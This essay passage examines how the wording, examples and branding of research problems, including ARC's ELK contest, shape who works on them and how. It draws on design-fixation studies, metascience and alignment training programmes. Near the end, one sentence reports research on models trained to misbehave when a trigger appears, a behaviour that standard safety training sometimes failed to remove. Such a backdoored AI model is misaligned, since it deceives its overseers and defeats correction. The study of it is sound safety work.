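ARC ran only one ELK contest, with one set of rules, so nobody knows what outsiders like that statistician would propose after reading a differently worded statement of the problem. Researchers in engineering and software design have tested smaller problems by giving people with similar training the same task in different words, or with and without an example, and comparing their designs. None of the experiments described here used an alignment problem.

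### A coffee cup with a forbidden straw

In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to produce as many solutions to a design problem as they could in an hour. Every student got a written statement of the problem, and half also got a picture of one solution. According to *Using Precedents in a Design Task*, the experimenters listed the characteristic features of the pictured solution beforehand, then counted how many of them appeared in each student's designs.

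One problem was to design a cheap, disposable coffee cup that would not spill. The brief, reproduced in cmudrc's *Ideation disposable spill proof coffee cup*, an entry in an online collection of design tasks, forbids straws and mouthpieces. Some students also saw a picture of a cup that had both, and they drew these forbidden parts more often than students who had only the text.

Jansson and Smith called this effect design fixation. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, note that it appeared in four design problems and that experienced designers showed it too.

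*Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) describes later attempts to reproduce this result as "largely unsuccessful" and reports a more careful one. The researchers found clear fixation when they showed the original picture to designers from the original discipline. The same picture had no effect on designers from other disciplines, and a new picture had no effect on anyone.

In 1996 Purcell and Gero found that mechanical engineers fixated on example designs but industrial designers did not. They suggested that industrial designers learn to value being different, and so treat an example as something to avoid. Vasconcelos also found in an experiment that examples can lead people away from similar ideas. Participants produced more ideas like one type of example and fewer like another.

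Purcell and colleagues suspect that an example is most likely to fixate designers when it relies on principles from their own discipline. If so, a sample strategy about loss functions should influence a machine learning researcher more than a statistician. Presenting the sample in words would not weaken its influence much, because students who only read a description of a familiar go-cart also reproduced some of its features.

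People who aren't shown an example may still fixate on their own first idea. In *Design fixation from initial examples*, half the students saw an example and the other half began with a design of their own. Those who began with their own design stuck to it more closely than the others stuck to the example.

### Using up the easy answers

Perttula and Liikkanen offer a less worrying explanation for part of the narrowing. Suppose a cup has five obvious designs, and a student would think of all five in an hour. If the experimenter shows her two of them at the start, she has only three left to add, so she produces less variety even if the examples have not affected her thinking. In an earlier experiment, Perttula and Liikkanen gave half the participants examples at the start and the other half the same examples after twenty minutes. The first group covered fewer kinds of solution.

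This kind of narrowing does little harm if the people who set the problem already know the examples. ARC, for instance, did not need entrants to send back its own strategies. But the explanation cannot account for everything Jansson and Smith found, because it doesn't explain why students drew more straws after seeing one. Perttula and Liikkanen add that designers may knowingly reuse the parts of an example that work and focus on the rest, as some ELK entrants did when they varied a penalty from ARC's report.

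### When examples help

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel on average. Ideas were also better when people copied more. The benefits were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between familiar ones.

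A similar trade-off appears in design contests. *Innovating with Generative AI*, a paper from August 2026, reviews research on these contests and reports that when entrants can see the leading submissions, their designs are better on average but much less original than when they cannot.

A contest whose entries are worse on average can still be more likely to produce one that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every entry in an open contest uses the same approach, which has a 30% chance of working, while entrants in a blind contest try ten unrelated approaches, each with a 5% chance. A typical entry in the open contest is six times as likely to work, but the chance that at least one entry works is 30% in the open contest and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in the blind one. The blind contest would be better for a problem like ELK, where one working method would be enough.

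Recent studies examine whether generative AI, which can supply endless examples, has the same effect. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, calls the experimental results so far contradictory because AI helps people produce more ideas but may also fixate them. It also cites earlier findings that polished images cause more fixation than rough sketches. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) studies fixation in the text and images that the AI systems themselves generate.

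### "Shall" and "might"

Problem statements can also influence people even when they contain no example. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, ran two randomized experiments in which postgraduate students with at least a year's experience of software development had an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper. Everyone got the same 25 wishes for the app. One group's list was headed "ideas" and contained sentences such as "The system might measure calorie intake". The other group's list was headed "requirements" and used "shall" instead of "might".

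The first experiment had 42 participants in Britain. The second had 34 in Finland, and its requirements also came in five levels of priority. Two judges scored each design from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. The table gives the average scores.

| | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First experiment: requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
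| Second experiment: ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second experiment: requirements with priorities | 2.06 | 3.12 |

When every design from the "ideas" group in the first experiment is paired with every design from the "requirements" group, the "ideas" design is more original in 66% of pairs, the "requirements" design is more original in 16%, and the rest are ties. The difference between the two percentages is Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, which Mohanani and colleagues report as 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.74). The effect is therefore probably real, but it could be anything from small to very large. The paper's first author was one of the judges in this experiment.

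Mohanani and colleagues treat the two lists as the same content in different frames, but a client who writes "shall" is requiring something, while one who writes "might" is only suggesting it. A designer who includes every item on the "shall" list may be reading the brief correctly. The loss of originality would then result from following instructions, not from bias.

A later study gives more reason to suspect bias. In *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) recorded 21 pairs of designers talking as they worked on the same app. Every pair got the "shall" version with priorities, and the researchers deliberately included inconsistent and badly thought-out requirements in the list. The pairs accepted a requirement or its priority without discussion 323 times and questioned one only 18 times. Only one pair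 mentioned needing to ask the client about an unclear requirement.

The study also counted 1,006 instances of fixation of all kinds, compared with 298 of critical thinking. That comparison is weaker evidence about wording, because about half the instances of fixation involved people accepting their own early ideas. No group received the "might" version, so the study cannot show that "shall" caused the lack of questions. The 18 professionals did no better than the 24 students, and more experienced developers showed more fixation.

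### Two mechanisms and their remedies

Together, these experiments can separate two mechanisms. Jansson and Smith changed only whether people saw an example, so their results show anchoring, the tendency to keep returning to a solution one has seen. Mohanani and colleagues gave no example and changed whether the wishes were presented as requirements, so their experiments are a better test of whether people treat a suggestion as a binding constraint.

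Newcomers could anchor on the worked strategies in the ELK report, which give them something to vary. ARC also advised that a solution would probably have to look inside the model, and entrants could easily take this suggestion as a rule.

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. The result with the forbidden straw suggests that a written warning may not be enough to prevent anchoring. Perttula and Liikkanen expect that two or more very different examples would work better. Teaching people about fixation may also help. Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius tested this in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, with 12 teams of master's students working on three of the 1991 problems. The teams that learned about fixation copied fewer features than the control group.

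To keep people from mistaking suggestions for rules, Mohanani and colleagues propose stating how important and how certain each item is. For example, a writer could state that there is an 80% chance the system will need encryption. ARC could similarly have put a number on its suspicion that better data alone would not solve ELK.

The cause of the wording effect is less certain than the effect itself. Mohanani and colleagues expected the word "requirements" to reduce originality by making the list seem more important, and people who got requirements did rate the list as more important. But across both experiments, controlling for these ratings only changed the correlation between a more structured list and originality from −0.43 to −0.40. Perceived importance therefore explained very little of the loss, although the team measured it with only one question.

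### From an hour to a career

Most of these tasks lasted about an hour, and many of the participants were students. Alignment research involves long professional projects with experienced teams and conflicting objectives. A researcher quoted in *Thinking inside the box*, from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, says little is known about how fixation occurs in such projects.

More time might weaken the effect. Perttula and Liikkanen found that people begin with common ideas and reach more unusual ones later, but many fixation experiments end after three or four ideas. An alignment researcher has years to question a problem statement and can also talk to the person who posed it.

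However, these experiments did not measure the effect of incentives, which is distinct from fixation. None of the students designing a fitness app risked a job by leaving out the calorie counter, but a researcher who hopes for a job or grant from whoever posed a problem may keep to its assumptions even after noticing that they are unnecessary.

An original solution can still be wrong. A judge can reward a login screen for being unusual, but an unusual training strategy that produces the human simulator does not help the owner of the vault. In both app experiments, the wording that made the designs less original also made them more practical. Stating an alignment problem narrowly might likewise produce fewer kinds of proposals but more proposals that work. Testing this would require a task on which researchers can check whether a proposal works.

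### An experiment on an alignment problem

The models that answer as Alice or Bob provide such a task, because researchers know the true answers to the questions. The experiment suggested earlier for the ELK prize would show whether ARC's statement narrowed the search, while this one would show which mechanism was responsible and whether the narrowing did harm.

The organizers could recruit 160 people with training in machine learning and give them a month. Everyone would get the same models, the same description of the harm and the same rule: any method is allowed, and the score is how much hidden knowledge it recovers from models the participants have not seen. The organizers would then make two changes at random, independently of each other:

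- Half the participants would also get a worked example with a flaw, a probe that reads the model's last layer, where it may pick up what the model is about to say instead of the truth.
- Half would read that the organizers expect the best methods to look inside the model.

To measure anchoring, the organizers would count how many people copied the choice of the last layer, as the students copied the straw. To detect the other mechanism, they would count how many people tried methods that only ask the model questions, and ask everyone at the end whether such methods were allowed. People who answered no would have mistaken advice for a rule. Those who answered yes but still looked inside the model might have found the advice convincing.

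Each comparison would have 80 people on either side. If 40% of people without the advice and only 20% of people with it tried questioning the model, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. The scores would show whether the groups with less variety also found worse methods.

The organizers could collect proposals after the first day and again at the end of the month. If people copied the flawed layer on the first day but dropped it by the end, anchoring would matter less in a field where people work on a problem for years. The organizers could also tell a random half of the participants that whoever wrote the organizers' favorite proposals would get an interview for a research job, and then hold the interviews. If those participants avoided questioning the model even though they knew it was allowed, rewording the problem statement would not be enough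 to bring such methods back.

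## Whether a branded problem keeps outsiders away

A better-worded problem statement helps only the people who read it. Everyone in the experiments on wording had already agreed to do the task, but a statistician or an economist can ignore alignment altogether. They may be more likely to avoid a branded problem, one whose name is still associated with the person or group that coined it. This worry combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

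| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The originator remains the judge of what counts as progress | Researchers drop work that the originator rejects | Others build on results that the originator never endorsed |
| Newcomers adopt the originator's methods | People with similar training use different methods if they learn of the problem from someone else | They use the same methods wherever they learn of it |
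| People with other methods stay out | More of them enter when the name or the originator is absent | The mix of people is the same either way |

Whether a problem's originator remains its judge seems to depend more on the success test than on the name. Hilbert's tenth problem bears his name, but he died in 1943, and other mathematicians could check the 1970 proof without him. ARC, by contrast, judged every entry in its contest, and its replies to readers settled what the rules meant. The later experiments on language models did not need ARC's approval, because anyone with the models can measure how often a probe is right.

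The similarity of the proposals in ARC's contest fits the claim about methods, but it could also arise because the problem has few natural approaches. The claim that outsiders stay away is the hardest to check, because people who stay out of a field leave no record there, though other sciences have better data on whether this happens.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies what happens to a research field when one of its leading figures dies early. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists in its initial sample, about 5% of the profession, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

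The team defined fields very narrowly. For each paper that a star's laboratory had published in the last five years of the star's life, it used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find the papers closest in content. Each list counted as one subfield and typically included about 60 papers by the time the star died. PubMed's method does not use citations or collaborations, so a group of collaborators could not form a subfield just by citing one another.

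The team then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. The comparison subfields came from papers in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a star of similar age. Without them, the effect would be easy to miss, because research topics tend to attract fewer papers over time. Suppose people who had never worked with the star published ten papers a year in both kinds of subfield. Later, they published nine a year where the star lived and 9.8 where the star died. A before-and-after comparison of the subfields that lost a star would show a decline, even though the death left them with almost 9% more of these papers than they would otherwise have had.

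After a star scientist died, people who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more in the star's subfield (the model's coefficient was 0.082, and e^0.082 − 1 ≈ 0.086), while former collaborators published 20.7% less. The new papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

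Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a star is enough to deter outsiders. Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders' output also rose more after the death of a more eminent star, by about 13% if the star had an above-average number of citations and by about 4% if not.

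Some barriers to outsiders seem to remain after the star is gone. Among the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders' output rose by 22% where research had been loosely connected but by only 7% where it had been tightly focused. It didn't rise at all where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the subfields may also differ in other ways, and the difference between 22% and 7% is not statistically significant.

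The study therefore supports the claim that people with other ideas stay out while a dominant figure is active, even if that person does nothing to exclude them. It does not show that this harms science as a whole. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping might help a new field, where people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. Alignment is a young field, so a defender of branded problems could use the study to argue that some deterrence does more good than harm.

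### Problems from anonymous companies

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied a setting where no prominent researcher was visible. Companies posted scientific problems on a website called InnoCentive, usually after their own laboratories had failed to solve them. Anyone could register, read a problem and send in a solution. Solvers did not know which company had posted a problem, and the companies' scientists judged the entries without knowing who had written them.

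The data cover 166 problems from 26 companies. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of a problem and 10 submitted solutions. The companies accepted solutions to 49 problems, or about 30%, which is a good result for problems their own staff had failed to solve.

To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had sent in solutions and got 320 complete replies. They asked each person how far the problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from the field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, but the standard error was 1.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 6.6%. The evidence was weaker when they left out entries from teams. The result is modest, since only 39 of the people who replied had won.

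That result also concerns who won, while the worry about branded problems is mostly about who enters. Among people who read a full problem statement, those whose stated interests matched the problem's discipline were more likely to submit a solution. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were less likely than men to enter but more likely to win if they did. So even on an anonymous website, some outsiders who might have done well did not enter.

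The study still shows that a published problem can attract useful people from other fields. In one case, an outside physicist used electromagnetism to solve a problem that a company had regarded as chemical engineering. Nearly three quarters of the winners had based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Outsiders may therefore contribute by noticing that a known method fits a problem to which the problem's owners had never thought to apply it.

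An outsider first has to understand the problem. InnoCentive's staff helped each company describe its problem, the prize and the criteria for winning in two or three pages that scientists from many fields could follow. The ELK report is much longer, and at least one reader of ARC's contest rules found the unfamiliar terms overwhelming. Replacing the name "eliciting latent knowledge" would not have helped that reader much.

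### The effect of a name alone

Neither study isolates the effect of a name. Azoulay and colleagues compare each subfield with itself over time, which cancels out anything that stays the same. The names of problems stay the same after a scientist dies, so the 8.6% effect comes from the person's absence. If alignment works the same way, people are staying away because ARC or Hubinger is active in the area, and a new name would not bring them in. On InnoCentive, every company was anonymous, so there were no branded problems to compare with unbranded ones.

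The two settings also differed in how solutions could be tested. A company can try a chemical process to see whether it works, but nobody can try an ELK strategy on a predictor that does not exist yet. An outsider who enters a contest like ELK's therefore depends much more on the judges.

An older contest, which Jeppesen and Lakhani use as their opening example, shows that judges can hinder an outsider even when the test is neutral. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. But the law defined success as accuracy to within a set fraction of a degree, so it did not favour astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, built a clock that kept time well enough on a ship. The open problem and its neutral test had attracted an outsider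 with a different method. Yet the board that judged the entries withheld much of the money for years, and Harrison got the last large payment only after Parliament intervened in 1773.

Testing the effect of the problem's name would be fairly cheap. Researchers could send the same two-page problem to 6,000 statisticians, economists and computer scientists, randomly varying only the heading. One heading would be "eliciting latent knowledge, a problem from ARC", another would give the problem's name without mentioning ARC, and the third would include neither. If 5% of the 2,000 people who saw the third version asked for the full statement, and only 3% of those who saw the ARC version did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The version with only the problem's name would show whether the phrase or the mention of ARC put people off.

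### An incubator for different approaches

Adam Shimi ran an alignment programme that tried to attract new approaches directly. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that the field had too few approaches to conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and how to solve it. He partly blamed mentoring, because nearly every training programme relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers picked up their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Newcomers then found it hard to explore very different approaches. Shimi had watched them adopt the originators' methods in this way.

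Shimi's answer was Refine, an incubator hosted by Conjecture, an AI safety company. From August to October 2022 it paid five people to develop their own research ideas. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people study alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing. Shimi mentored all of them, hoping that a generalist could comment on any approach without passing on a preference for one.

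The programme was designed to escape inherited assumptions, but it still relied on established researchers to help introduce the subject and help judge the results. The reading list for the period before the programme included *My research methodology* by Christiano, an originator of ELK, and essays by Wentworth and by Hubinger, an originator of inner alignment. Hubinger and Wentworth were also among five researchers who had agreed to look at some of the participants' output and say whether it excited them.

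Refine did not reach its goal. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, reports that none of the five participants had become a researcher with a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not very different from existing ones, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Shimi was pleased with much else, including about 25 published posts and participants who said they would highly recommend the programme.

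He blames the advertising, the selection of participants and the structure of the programme. Refine had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He writes that there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS, a programme that drew people from a wider range of fields, also had trouble getting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

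If linguists don't apply because they never saw an advertisement, neither the problem's name nor its originator's fame kept them away, and wider advertising would be the remedy. If they saw the advertisement and still did not apply, that would be better evidence that something about the field put them off.

A sample of five is also too small to show much. If each participant had a one-in-ten chance of producing a radically new agenda within three months, the chance that none did would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even with a one-in-three chance each, all five would fail about 13% of the time.

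Shimi's ideas for improving Refine show how difficult its goal was. He would have given participants a quick tour of existing research at the start and had them look for holes in current models of alignment. This would probably have made their work more relevant, but it might also have passed on the assumptions that Refine was meant to avoid. People who know nothing of the existing arguments often repeat known mistakes, but learning those arguments well may make it harder to think of anything else.

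By then, Shimi had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it left the next generation with the hard question of what anyone has to do to solve alignment. He planned no second cohort. He praised SERI MATS, a larger programme that pairs each newcomer with an established researcher, although he had earlier criticised that model for limiting new ideas. In the discussion that followed, he said the main thing he did not expect SERI MATS to provide was contact with people of very different backgrounds.

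### Problems for existing disciplines

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million. The fund's research agenda groups open problems under established fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A game theorist can therefore start with a problem in familiar terms, without knowing who first raised it or what the alignment community calls it.

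This removes much of the branding but not the choice of methods. The problems for complexity theorists include questions about debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the fund opened, helped propose debate in 2018. A complexity theorist who has never heard of him could still work on his approach. The institute and its partners also still decide which applications to fund, though applicants can take a rejected idea to another funder.

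In early 2026 the fund announced its first grants, for about 60 projects in eight countries. That is far more people than Refine reached, but the total does not show how many were new to alignment. To find out, one would have to check what both the successful and the rejected applicants had published before. Even if many were newcomers, that would not show that the wording had attracted them, because the fund also offered substantial grants and access to computing power. An economist might have applied just as readily to work on ELK, under that name, for the same money.

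### What a name is good for

A name also helps outsiders by giving them something to search for. Papers by Mallen et al. and Cywiński et al. both use "eliciting latent knowledge" in their titles, although neither keeps ARC's worst-case standard. A newcomer who searches for the phrase will find ARC's report, criticism of it, and experiments that follow different rules. Before 2021, a newcomer would have had to know the terms "ontology identification" and "pointers problem" and realise that they were closely related.

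Stating a problem separately for each discipline can undo this advantage. Suppose 30 people are working on one problem under six different names, with five people using each name. Anyone who searches for one name will find the work of at most five of them. The game theorist and the cognitive scientist may each feel welcome but never discover that they are working on the same problem.

A named problem usually has a text that people can cite and criticise. Critics of ELK can point to the limit on computation, and critics of inner alignment can point to the definition of an optimizer. "The alignment problem" has no single originator or text, and Grietzer found six different problems under that name. When Wentworth questioned what outer alignment covered, Hubinger could say what he had meant and later admit that his definitions had been too narrow. No one has the standing to do that for the broader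 phrase. An originator who rules on what a problem covers can be a nuisance to people with other approaches, but can also keep a discussion from turning into an argument about words.

Names also make results easier to compare, but only if people agree on what to measure. The models that answer as Alice or Bob gave researchers a common test for comparing probes. Two papers that share only the name ELK may measure quite different things.

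Newcomers may not have to choose between the originators' approaches, because parts of the field have developed shared methods. People often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on theories, methods or concepts. But the philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, that at least some strands of empirical alignment research are unified enough for philosophers to study them as a science. Researchers in these strands test a recognisable set of techniques, make general causal claims, and build on one another's work.

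One of Dung's examples begins with training on human feedback. Later researchers replaced much of that feedback with judgements by another model that follows a written list of principles. Others trained models to behave badly whenever a trigger appeared and found that the standard techniques, including training on human feedback, sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. People can understand and extend all this work without accepting ARC's worst-case standard or the 2019 definition of inner alignment.

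Dung leaves it open whether alignment research as a whole has a single subject. Several of his main examples also come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so they support the claim that established groups share methods more than the claim that outsiders can easily join in. Shared methods may even make it harder for outsiders to join. In the study of the life sciences, outsiders seemed to enter tightly focused subfields less readily, even after the star scientist had died.

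Dung wants people from outside the discipline, including the public, to scrutinise alignment research, because many of its results depend on value judgements. For example, a researcher who reports that training has made a model more helpful must decide what counts as helpful. Users may give low ratings to long, careful answers because reading them takes effort, even if those answers would help them more. If so, a model trained on the ratings is less helpful than it appears. A psychologist who studies how people learn could show this, but the finding would not count if the success test required a new training method.
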